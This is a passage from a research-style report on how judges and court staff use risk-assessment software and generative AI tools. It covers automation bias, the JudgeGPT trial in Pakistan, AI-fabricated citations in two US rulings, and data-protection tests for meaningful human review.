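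Lenient decisions also rose, by about 15 percentage points, for people who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. Judges could tell without the software that these people were low risk, so the recommendation must have affected their decisions in some way other than by informing them.

Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. If a judge releases somebody who then commits a crime, the public sees a mistake, whereas nobody can show that keeping the same person in jail was unnecessary. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with whoever wrote it.

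In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when the expected blame for releasing a defendant exceeds the expected burden on the judge of detaining them. Suppose the judge sees a 20% chance that a defendant will offend or miss court, and rates the blame for that at 10, so the expected blame is 2. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge rates as a burden of 3, so the expected burden is 1.5 and the judge sets bail. If a recommendation to release cuts the blame to 6 without changing the judge's estimate of the risk, the expected blame falls to 1.2 and the judge releases the defendant.

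Other evidence fits this account. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. After Virginia introduced its tool for sex offenders, their sentences fell overall, even though the tool could only recommend longer ones. Low scores may have let judges be lenient with less fear of blame. Fear of blame can also make judges harsher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct before trial hardly changed.

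This does not prove that blame was the cause in Kentucky. Judges there may have followed the recommendation because the legislature had made it and they thought they should respect that. Both explanations lead to a similar problem for human oversight. Training might correct automation bias, but a judge who follows a recommendation as protection from blame may not trust the software at all, so a warning about its error rate will make little difference.

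### When judges overrule the tool

Judges in all these places rejected much of the advice. In Virginia, fewer than half of the people with a ticked box got the alternative punishment. In Dane County, judges who had the printout went against it in about a quarter of cases, and about 70% of those overrides were more lenient than the recommendation. Frequent overrides are a sign of healthy independence only if the overrides are good decisions.

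Judges in Virginia had a defensible reason for some of their overrides. The tool gave young people higher scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have long given the young lighter sentences because they are less to blame. If judges had followed the tool completely, the gap in imprisonment between young and older defendants would have grown by 15 percentage points instead of 4. That leniency also limited how much the tool could reduce crime, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the tool strictly would have meant less imprisonment overall but longer sentences for the young; predicting who will reoffend doesn't show which outcome is better.

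Other overrides are harder to defend. In the Virginia courts where the score had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient with a white defendant who had a high score than with a Black defendant who had the same score. Racial gaps in sentencing grew in those courts, partly for this reason and partly because Black defendants had higher scores. Statewide, the researchers found no evidence of an increase. Most felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors helped settle many of those sentences, so the decisions were not always the judge's alone.

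Bail is a better test of whether overrides are mistakes, because the law gives judges fewer aims to weigh. In the large mid-Atlantic city studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The judges saw both risk scores and a recommendation. The data start in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

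Judges may override the tool simply because they prefer to release more people. To account for this, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how the 80 with the lowest scores would have behaved. Some of those 80 were in jail, so the researchers could not observe how they would have behaved if released. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more people than others. The researchers used the results of the more lenient judges to estimate the missing outcomes.

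At a fixed release rate, overrides amount to swaps, in which the judge detains someone the tool would have released and releases someone it would have detained. A swap reduces misconduct only if the judge knows something useful about those two people that the score leaves out.

In one city, judges who overrode the tool raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. That is 24 more people missing court or facing a new arrest for every 1,000 released. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random. The other 10% did better than the tool, but the sample had only 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so that is about six people.

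The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the tool did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs that court officers had noted. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

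These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA in every case would have produced more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. Part of the difference comes from how strict the PSA was. It recommended cash bail in 36% of the Dane County cases, while judges deciding alone ordered it in 25%. A stricter rule will impose cash bail on more people who would have turned up for court without it, even if it ranks people by risk just as well as the judge. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the release rate fixed. The mid-Atlantic city they studied also used a different tool, which it had built itself and tested on local defendants, and which predicted misconduct almost as well as much more complex software.

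Whether judges should override risk scores more or less often therefore depends on the tool and the judge. A rule that simply encouraged overrides would have helped in Dane County if it stopped judges from following a weak score, but it would probably have led to more crime and missed hearings in the other city.

### Volunteers and pooled studies

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because every participant sees the same cases and the researchers already know what each defendant went on to do. But the participants are usually members of the public rather than judges, and their answers don't affect what happens to the defendants.

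Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise two such studies from 2019. Green and Chen found that people who saw an algorithm's predictions were more accurate than people who did not, but still considerably less accurate than the algorithm. On average, then, they would have done better by relying on it more, though an average like this can easily conceal over-reliance in some cases. The advice reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but its effect differed by race when the defendant was high risk.

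Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi found that participants changed their predictions after seeing the algorithm's advice in 7% of cases. The rate is higher among cases where participants and the algorithm disagreed, because advice can change a prediction only when the two differ. If they had disagreed in 30% of cases, for example, participants would have changed their predictions in nearly a quarter of those cases. Participants had also already given an answer, which may have made them less willing to follow the advice than a judge who sees the score first.

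Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 studies of real courts and agencies that adopted risk tools. After adoption, the odds of imprisonment fell by 37% and the odds of reoffending by 15%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, which is debatable for imprisonment. If 40% of defendants had been imprisoned before, a 37% drop in the odds would lower that share to about 30%.

The better reason for caution is that Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low, and more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. Places often adopt a risk tool as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people, so comparing the years before and after can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of the other changes. Kentucky's 2011 law, for instance, also required police to stop arresting people for many minor offences, and Albright had to remove those cases before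 measuring anything else.

### Is over-reliance ruled out?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far does not suggest that judges rely too much on these tools or use them as mental shortcuts. They point to frequent overrides and to the lack of a significant effect on errors in Dane County. They also cite Virginia, where judges seemed to use the score less over time, although one might have expected them to grow more dependent on it.

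The review's conclusion is a fair description of the average judge with a simple risk score. These studies show that American judges don't always do what the software recommends. The conclusion is less reassuring about automation bias, mainly because judges can override a tool often and still be heavily influenced by it. In Kentucky, judges had released people without money bail in 32% of all cases before the law changed, although 90% were low or moderate risk. Even after a rise of 50%, they would still have been rejecting the new recommendation about half the time. A researcher who counted only overrides would have concluded that the judges were very independent, and missed one of the largest effects measured in this field. The review does not discuss Albright's study.

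The evidence is also narrow, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge. It covers a few tools, nearly all in the United States, and only one randomised trial in a court. Their search for studies was selective. The main evidence on change over time comes from Virginia, where judges may have used the score less because they did not find it useful. Judges might have come to rely more on a more accurate tool, just as Texas registry staff checked their filing software less as it improved.

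Judges may also find a risk score unusually easy to resist. The facts behind most scores, such as age and past convictions, are already in the file. The judge has often seen hundreds of similar defendants and has a view before looking at the score. The score also comes with no argument that might persuade a judge who disagrees. The review leaves out tools that find cases or write documents, so its conclusion doesn't extend to them.

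Most field studies lack advice that the researchers know to be wrong. No court could ethically give judges false risk scores for real defendants, but judges have occasionally received wrong advice through human error. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines, which recommend a sentence using a fixed calculation. People had sometimes made mistakes in the calculation, so some recommendations were too high and others too low. These errors changed the sentences that judges imposed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the same study as evidence of anchoring among judges, not in their discussion of how judges respond to software.

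## How judges and clerks use AI research and drafts

A research memo or draft judgment contains reasons and citations, unlike a risk score, and a law clerk has often worked on it before the judge reads it. Its errors can therefore look persuasive, and the judge may not know where they came from. The evidence on these tools includes a large trial in Pakistan, a survey of American federal judges, and letters in which two judges explained how false material got into their rulings.

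### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and about 1.86 million cases were waiting in its trial courts in 2024. To test whether an AI assistant could help, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that shares its name with the paper by Ferrari and colleagues. *Courts of Tomorrow* reports their trial with 1,559 volunteer judges, about half of the country's trial judges.

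JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which are now several generations old. When a judge types a question, the program turns it into search terms and searches 128,292 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes, which the researchers had split into short passages. It adds the ten best matches to the question, and the model writes an answer with footnotes that open the passages. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only the cases it has been given, which should make invented citations much rarer. But the search ranks passages by keywords, so a relevant precedent that uses different words may never reach the model.

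The researchers assigned judges to three groups. The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with homework that used JudgeGPT. This course warned judges about invented citations and had them practise checking answers against the sources. The general course covered technology and law without teaching judges to use JudgeGPT.

| Group | Judges | Had JudgeGPT | Course | Average logins | Average prompts |
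|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Targeted | 56 | 212 |
| General training | 180 | Yes | General | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | General | None | None |

The averages estimate how far each group's use exceeded the control group's, which was zero. Press accounts of the design differ. For example, Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) says the last group had no training, but according to the paper, that group took the general course.

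These totals overstate the effect of the targeted course, because most judges who took it got the tool five to eleven months before the general-training group did. The difference is still large when prompts are counted from the week each judge got access. After 40 weeks, judges who took the targeted course, which involved about nine hours of lectures and some homework, had sent more than 200 prompts on average, and those with general training had sent fewer than 50.

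However, not every comparison between the groups was randomized. According to the trial's analysis plan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges signed up in February 2024. The researchers randomly chose 487 to start immediately, and the other 492 served as the control group until September, when they were due to get the same tool and course. So only the other 580 judges, who started in February 2025, could have ended up in any of the three groups. The early volunteers may have been keener on AI.

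The survey results fit that suspicion. Among all the judges who replied, targeted training raised the share who said they often used generative AI by about 13 percentage points. When Mehmood and colleagues counted only the trained judges who started in February 2025, the increase was about eight points, which could be due to chance.

About 55% of the control group said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, presumably through public chatbots, and detection software classified about 15% of the text in the group's judgments as AI-generated. The trial therefore can't show how judges with AI differ from judges without it.

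### What the judges asked for

The researchers could read the judges' prompts. For the average user, about 40% were general questions about the law. Another 17% were requests to improve text the judge had already written, 15% were requests for new text, 12% were requests for statutes or precedents, and 8% were questions about how to rule in a particular case.

Mehmood and colleagues also used a language model to sort the prompts by how much work the judge handed over. In more than half, the judge only sought information. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the result and wanted the tool to write, edit or format it. In another fifth, the judge delegated something substantial, such as deciding the outcome, working out the reasons or writing an opinion with little guidance. One judge asked whether to grant bail to an accused man whose name the investigating officer had added to a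 smuggling case.

Brazil's rules would class prompts as low risk if the judge had already decided the result, and would class many of the delegating prompts as high risk. Pakistani judges sent JudgeGPT roughly equal numbers of each kind through the same text box, so a court that registered the tool under a single risk level would misclassify much of its use.

A prompt asking an AI to decide a case does not prove that the judge let it decide. A judge who has privately decided to refuse bail might ask the AI whether to grant it to test that view, then ignore the answer. The logs record the prompt but not how the judge used the answer.

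The targeted course led judges to use AI more for improving and summarising text and less for general legal questions, which the lecturers had warned were especially likely to produce invented answers. The researchers also describe a shift towards prompts in which the judge had already made the decision and wanted the tool to carry it out.

That is encouraging, but the number of delegating prompts can rise even as their share falls, if judges send more prompts overall. If targeted training cut the share from 25% to 15%, a judge with general training who sent 50 prompts would delegate about 12 times, while a judge with targeted training who sent 200 would delegate 30 times. A court that wants less delegation should track the number of delegating prompts as well as their share.

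### Where the 6.3% comes from

The trial's best-known result, a 6.3% rise in resolved cases, does not compare the three groups of judges. Pakistan publishes case totals by district rather than by judge, and the latest figures available to the researchers were for 2024, before the general-training and control groups had started.

They instead calculated the share of each district's judges who were among the first 487, and compared how the number of resolved cases changed across districts in 2024. They estimate that a district with every judge in that first wave would resolve about 9,240 more cases a year than a district with none. The median district had about 20% of its judges in the first wave, which implies about 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of the roughly 29,200 that the average district resolves.

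The official records are a strength because judges could not inflate them to please the researchers. Districts with high and low shares had also followed similar trends before 2024, and the estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out each region in turn. But the number of judges who volunteered in each district was not random, even though the choice of which volunteers went first was. A district with many judges keen to try new methods might have sped up in 2024 anyway.

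The size of the effect is hard to believe. The average district has about 20 judges, so a 20% share is four judges. Each would have had to resolve about 460 more cases in a year to account for the 1,848 extra cases, when judges in the trial typically decided about 1,400. They sent only a little over 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks, which means roughly two extra cases per prompt. Some judges may have passed on what they learned to colleagues, or worked differently after the course even without the tool, but that would still leave much of the increase unexplained.

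The paper's summary statistics also list a district share of 48, though a share cannot be more than 1, and a standard deviation of 4.9, where the text gives 0.20. If those values went into the main calculation, a few districts could account for much of the result. A separate comparison of districts above and below the median share also showed a rise in resolved cases, so the direction of the effect is more credible than the figure of 6.3%.

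Judges with JudgeGPT reported spending about as many hours a week on legal research as the control group. If they did close more cases in the same hours, they spent less time on each one. This is a gain if the tool saved them typing, but a loss if they read less of the file.

### Faster judgments and correct ones

Mehmood and colleagues found no signs that speed had harmed quality. Appeals fell by less than 1% of the average rate of 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. A language model that compared judgments from before and after the training tended to rate the later ones as better. Neither result is strong evidence of whether judges decided cases correctly.

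A mistake can affect the appeal rate only if a litigant notices it and can afford to appeal. Suppose the judge in the dispute over the leaking roof relies on a precedent that JudgeGPT summarised wrongly. A homeowner without a lawyer would probably assume that the judge knew the law, and pay the builder rather than appeal.

Even a fairly serious problem could fail to show up in these figures. Suppose the tool added ten wrong judgments to every 1,000 that trained judges gave, and one in 20 of the people who wrongly lost appealed as a result. If trained judges decided a fifth of a district's cases, appeals there would rise by 0.1 per 1,000 cases, which is within the estimate's margin of error of about 0.2 either way.

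Timing can also distort the appeal rate. The data include a judgment from December 2024 as a resolved case but exclude an appeal filed against it in January 2025. So when courts speed up, the appeal rate can drop for a while even if litigants are just as unhappy. The researchers would rather know how often higher courts reverse the judgments, but in Pakistan it could take several years to find out.

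GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, produced the grades. It assessed clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality by comparing judgments that each of 259 judges wrote before and after the training. It rated the later judgment higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group, though this difference could be due to chance.

Two Pakistani lawyers graded 90 of the same pairs as a check. When neither called a tie, they agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the model 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The model is thus about as reliable as a second lawyer at this task, but the lawyers often disagreed about which judgment was better.

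A more serious problem is that the graders compared only the finished judgments. A judgment can set out clearly and logically that the homeowner agreed to pay £40,000 when the recording of the hearing shows the opposite, and someone would have to check the evidence to find that error. The judges also supplied the judgments as part of the course, so they could have chosen their better ones. A language model may also favour text that another language model has polished.

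The trial did not measure how many of JudgeGPT's wrong answers judges caught. That would have required knowing which answers were wrong and what each judge did with them. Counts of logins and prompts do not show this, because a judge who rejected every wrong answer could have the same counts as one who copied them all. Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to verify JudgeGPT's references, but the trial does not show how many did.

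### What American federal judges report

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey sent to 502 randomly chosen federal judges in December 2025, of whom 112 replied. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who uses AI to make timelines, co-wrote the study but saw only anonymized replies.

About 62% of the judges who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by document review, at about 16%. Of the 110 judges who answered the question, two said they used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, and two said they used it to make decisions.

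Some judges don't seem to think of the tools they use as AI. Fifteen of those who ticked "I don't use AI in my work" had reported using one of the tools listed in an earlier question, three of them weekly. A rule requiring judges to verify all AI output will not help much if a judge mistakes an AI-written summary in a familiar legal database for an ordinary search result.

The survey also asked judges how others in their chambers used AI. About 40% said their staff used it for legal research, ten points more than the share who said they did so themselves, while 45% said their staff did not use it at all. These answers probably understate actual use, because clerks have little reason to report each use and some have good reason to hide it. Two judges wrote that they did not know whether or how their staff used AI. Another judge does not use AI but has a spouse who uses it and shares the findings.

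Rules on AI varied widely between chambers. A third of judges allowed staff to use it, a fifth formally banned it, 18% discouraged it, and 24% had no official policy. Some policies have exceptions. For example, one judge with a formal ban lets clerks use AI for research in Westlaw, a legal database, and one who encourages AI forbids clerks to use it to write orders. About 61% of judges said the court administration had offered no training on AI, or were not sure whether it had.

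All these percentages come from the 22% of judges who answered. The researchers give a margin of error of about nine points, which covers only chance variation in which judges were asked, not possible differences between those who answered and the 390 who didn't. The true rate among the 502 judges asked could be anywhere from 14%, if none of those 390 used AI, to 91%, if all of them did.

Neither extreme is likely, and the survey could overstate or understate AI use. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to respond, but judges who use it may have preferred to keep quiet, especially since a senator had demanded explanations from two colleagues two months earlier. The survey is weakest on the appeal courts, where only six of 51 judges replied.

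### How errors passed through two judges' chambers

Judges Julien Xavier Neals and Henry T. Wingate sent letters describing how their chambers work in reply to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee (Neals, 2025; Wingate, 2025).

| | Neals, New Jersey | Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Opinion in a securities lawsuit, 30 June 2025 | Temporary order against a state law, 20 July 2025 |
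| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool and task | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, to help draft from public court filings |
| Checks skipped | Several levels of review, including citation checks | Several levels of review, including citation checks |
| Who raised the errors | The defendants' lawyers | The defendants |
| Taken off the public record | 23 July | 23 July |
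| Changes afterwards | Written ban on generative AI for research and drafting; stricter review | Second clerk reviews every draft; staff print and attach all cited cases |

Grassley (2025) lists the errors that the lawyers found in Neals's opinion. The opinion quoted statements that nobody had accused the defendants of making. It attributed quotations to earlier decisions that did not contain them. It also claimed that other courts had refused to dismiss lawsuits that they had in fact dismissed. The last error was particularly dangerous because the defendants were asking Neals to dismiss the lawsuit against them. The opinion was public for more than three weeks before anybody told Neals about the errors.

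Wingate's order stood for only three days, but according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, it immediately paused a state law that bans diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. Wingate blamed the order's mistakes on "a lapse in human oversight" and a failure to confirm information, and said they did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result.

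The two judges gave almost the same explanation. Each said that an early draft went onto the court's public record by mistake, before the usual review. Neither explained how a draft came to be filed as a final ruling or said whether he had read it himself, although Grassley had asked Neals what review he and his staff had done.

The lesson depends on whether anyone reviewed the draft. If a judge read and approved it, the review missed the errors, and more careful reading would help. If nobody but the author read it, the problem was that somebody could issue a ruling without review, which more careful reading would not fix.

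Neals's main remedy was to put his spoken ban in writing, which makes it harder to forget or misunderstand. But the intern had already broken both the spoken ban and the law school's ban on generative AI in internships. Neals also had to exempt ordinary research tools because his staff can't avoid the AI built into them. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and law professors criticised the ban, arguing that courts would gain more by embracing the technology.

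A ban can also make the remaining errors harder to find. One judge in the survey wrote that staff could lose their jobs for using AI, and another wrote that they could lose their jobs for citing invented cases. A clerk who breaks such a rule is unlikely to mention it, so the judge won't know which draft needs extra checking. The intern in New Jersey did not disclose using ChatGPT.

Wingate's remedy, attaching a printout of every cited case to the draft, is more practical. Staff can't print a case that does not exist, so this should expose invented cases before the draft reaches the judge. It would catch false quotations and misreported outcomes only if someone read the printouts. It would not catch words falsely attributed to a party, which a reviewer can check only against that party's own documents. Printing the cases would therefore not, by itself, have caught any of the three kinds of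 error in Neals's opinion.

Neither judge described a change to how documents are filed, the step that failed in both courts. A second clerk's review does not help if staff can still put an unreviewed draft on the public record.

The federal courts issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, after both rulings. It recommends independently verifying all AI output and warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI, as the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley. It also reminds judges and staff that they are accountable for work they do with AI's help. These suggestions apply equally to interns, clerks and judges, and don't specify which of them should do the checking.

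### Layered review

In most chambers, a clerk checks what the tool produced, a second clerk sometimes checks the draft, and then the judge reads it. This layered review can work very well. Suppose a set of draft judgments contained 100 errors, and each of three reviewers caught 80% of the errors that reached them. The first reviewer would miss 20, the second would miss four, and the judge would miss fewer than one on average.

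The calculation assumes that everyone checks as carefully as they would alone, but later reviewers know that somebody has already checked. Suppose the first clerk still catches 80% of the errors, but the second clerk and the judge read mainly for style and each catch 10% of those that remain. Then about 16 of the 100 errors get through, even though three people have approved every draft. If both clerks use the same citation-checking software, the second may also miss the same errors as the first.

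In the roof dispute, a clerk might ask a research tool whether the homeowner's letter restarted the limitation period. The tool answers yes and links to a precedent. The clerk opens the link, sees a real case about limitation and adds it to the memo. The judge has worked with this clerk for two years and has never found a bad citation, so the judge relies on the memo. Neither of them has read the paragraph that decides the case, where the court said that a letter disputing the amount does not restart the period.

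A judge could reasonably trust a clerk's memo when clerks did all the research themselves. A clerk had to find a case to cite it, and usually read at least part of it, so a well-chosen citation was evidence of work. An AI tool can now supply an equally plausible citation in seconds, so a memo that looks the same is much weaker evidence of what the clerk has done. A clerk's good record from before using AI is also a poor guide to the clerk's work with it.

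One judge in Jaitley and colleagues' survey had this worry even about human staff, because a judge who edits their work could miss a nuance that would have been obvious when doing the work personally. The judge thought AI multiplied the risk. Another judge, who has between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, doubted that chambers would spot invented cases in lawyers' filings unless the opposing lawyers pointed them out. Opponents did provide the last check in New Jersey and Mississippi, but many litigants have no lawyer, and in an undefended claim there is no opponent to catch errors.

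In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley argues that it does not matter which member of staff caused the errors, just as a lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. He is right about responsibility, but for preventing the next error, it matters a great deal who used the tool and who assumed that somebody else had checked.

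### What is known about clerks

The survey and the letters are both indirect evidence about clerks, because in them judges describe other people's work. The closest thing to a test is an anecdote from the survey, in which a law clerk wrote a memo for her judge and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake.

She was unusually well placed to notice because she had just done the research herself. A clerk who starts with the AI memo has no list of real cases to compare it with. The anecdote is also weak evidence of how often such tools fail, because the judge did not know which tool she had used, and people are more likely to repeat a story about ten fake cases than one about a sound memo.

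An experiment with lawyers or law students could compare reviewing an AI memo with doing the research from scratch, which courts can't safely test on real cases. Researchers could add a false citation and a misreported outcome to an AI memo and remove an argument from it. They could then ask half the participants to review the memo and the other half to research the question themselves, and count each group's errors. Students would be reasonable stand-ins for interns like the one in New Jersey, and recent graduates for new law clerks.

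Such a study would probably make reviewers look better than they are. People who know that researchers are watching tend to look for a trap, and they have only one memo to read rather than a week's worth. Because participants work alone, the study would also miss the main weakness of layered review, which is that reviewers may rely on a colleague's check. To test for this, researchers would have to pass the same memo from a clerk to a judge and tell the judge truthfully that the clerk had already checked it.

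Results from law students would apply even less to registry staff. A student looks for errors in a long legal argument, while a registry clerk may approve hundreds of filings in a day, nearly all of them correct. The Texas staff who checked their filing software less as it improved had learned over months to expect correct filings, and an afternoon's experiment can't easily reproduce that.

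## How to tell real review from quick approval

A registry clerk who reads hundreds of correct filings a day leaves almost the same record as one who has stopped reading them, because both approve nearly everything. Data protection law has had to distinguish real review from quick approval because some of its rules apply only when no person had a real part in a decision. Its tests have mostly come up in disputes about lenders and employers, and some suit courts better than others.

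### The legal tests

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. The article still applies if a person signs whatever the software produces. Under the official guidance, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

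A reviewer can agree with the software without committing a breach. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the early thinking of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO was concerned about reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

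An order to pay £40,000 for a leaking roof has a legal effect on the homeowner, so if a judge signed an AI draft of it unread, the decision would fall within the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR. A builder trading as a company would get no such protection, because the GDPR protects only individuals. The GDPR applies to courts, but data protection authorities cannot supervise them when they act judicially, so the homeowner would have to raise the point with another judge or a supervisory body within the judiciary. Criminal courts mostly come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, which has its own rule on automated decisions.

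The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) extended Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in case C-634/21, concerns a woman whose loan application a lender rejected after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but not how it weighted the factors, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

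The CJEU wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to the applicant, and the bank generally couldn't because it wouldn't know the method.

This applies to courts only by analogy. The closest parallel in the roof dispute would come after judgment, if the homeowner asked to pay in instalments and the court bought a score of the homeowner's ability to pay. If judges almost always refused instalments to low scorers, the score could itself count as the decision. The analogy is weaker for the risk scores in Dane County, both because they are American and because judges there went against the recommendation in about a quarter of cases.

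SCHUFA gives less guidance on draft judgments. The CJEU looked at how strongly the bank relied on the score, but did not say how much checking by a bank employee would have led to a different ruling. A judge who accepts nearly every draft from a very accurate tool might seem to rely on it as strongly as the bank relied on the score, even after reading each draft carefully.

The Dutch data protection authority published guidance on this kind of review in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. This works well when a judge reviews a risk score and can hear, for example, about a hospital stay that explains a missed court date. It is less useful for a draft judgment based on the whole file, because there may be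 no further facts to consider and the judge has to check how the software used the facts in the file.

Enforcement has so far done little to clarify the test. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports a fine under Article 22 that Uber has appealed. The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts without any human decision, so the authority did not have to prove that a reviewer had approved decisions without really examining them.

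### The UK's version

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 of the GDPR through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. This power is worrying when applied to courts, because a minister could in theory declare that a judge is meaningfully involved just by clicking to approve a decision.

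Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. UK law now generally allows solely automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and enable them to comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. A court might argue that a hearing and a right of appeal already provide most of this.

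Parallel rules for law enforcement have been fully in force since 5 February 2026, according to the official text of *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). They allow an authority to withhold the safeguards where necessary to avoid obstructing a legal procedure, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as it reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement. The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, treating a decision as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A judge who could have read a draft but never did would meet this test but not the ordinary one.

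Under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind it. The reviewer should do this for every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions without meaningful human involvement. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved.

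The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that the guidance does not cover law enforcement. Like its EU counterparts, the ICO cannot supervise courts acting judicially, but it may still influence judges through a statutory code it must also write. According to Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*, the code is not expected to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take it into account in relevant proceedings, so judges may have to decide whether a bank's reviewers read enough, even though nobody checks whether the judges themselves do.

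### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Suppose 2% of a tool's outputs are wrong, and a careful reviewer catches 80% of those and never rejects a correct one. That reviewer rejects 1.6% of all outputs and accepts 98.4%, while a reviewer who checks nothing accepts 100%.

A difference that small takes a long time to show up. The careful reviewer has about a one in five chance (0.984^100) of accepting 100 outputs in a row, and that chance doesn't fall below 5% until around 186 outputs. A judge who reviews a few drafts a week could therefore read every word and still approve every draft for most of a year.

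A lower acceptance rate can also mislead. A reviewer who rejected 16 of every 1,000 outputs at random would also accept 98.4%, but would catch only about one in 60 wrong outputs.

A better measure is the number of errors that get through:

errors passed = N × e × (1 − r × d)

Here N is the number of outputs, e is the share that are wrong, r is the share that somebody reviews, and d is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs under review that reviewers catch. The formula assumes that the court chooses outputs for review at random.

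In this example, 50 of 1,000 draft judgments are wrong, so e is 0.05. Careful reading takes 20 minutes a draft and catches 80% of the errors. The table also includes judges who skim every draft for two minutes and, we assume, catch 8%.

| How judges review 1,000 drafts | Hours | Errors caught | Errors passed | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read all of them carefully | 333 | 40 | 10 | 96% |
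| Read a random tenth carefully | 33 | 4 | 46 | 99.6% |
| Skim all of them | 33 | 4 | 46 | 99.6% |
| Sign all of them unread | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |

Skimming every draft and carefully reading a tenth of them have the same results here, but skimming appears to involve more oversight. On the ICO's approach, the 900 drafts that nobody read had no meaningful human involvement, while a judge at least looked at the skimmed drafts. A court that reports only r, the share reviewed, would report 100% for the skimmed drafts. It would have to measure d to find out that 46 errors got through.

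Careful reading takes about eight hours and 20 minutes for each error it catches, whether the judges read all of the drafts or a random tenth, so reading only a tenth doesn't make better use of their time. It saves the court 300 hours but lets through 36 more wrong judgments.

### Time, edits and opened sources

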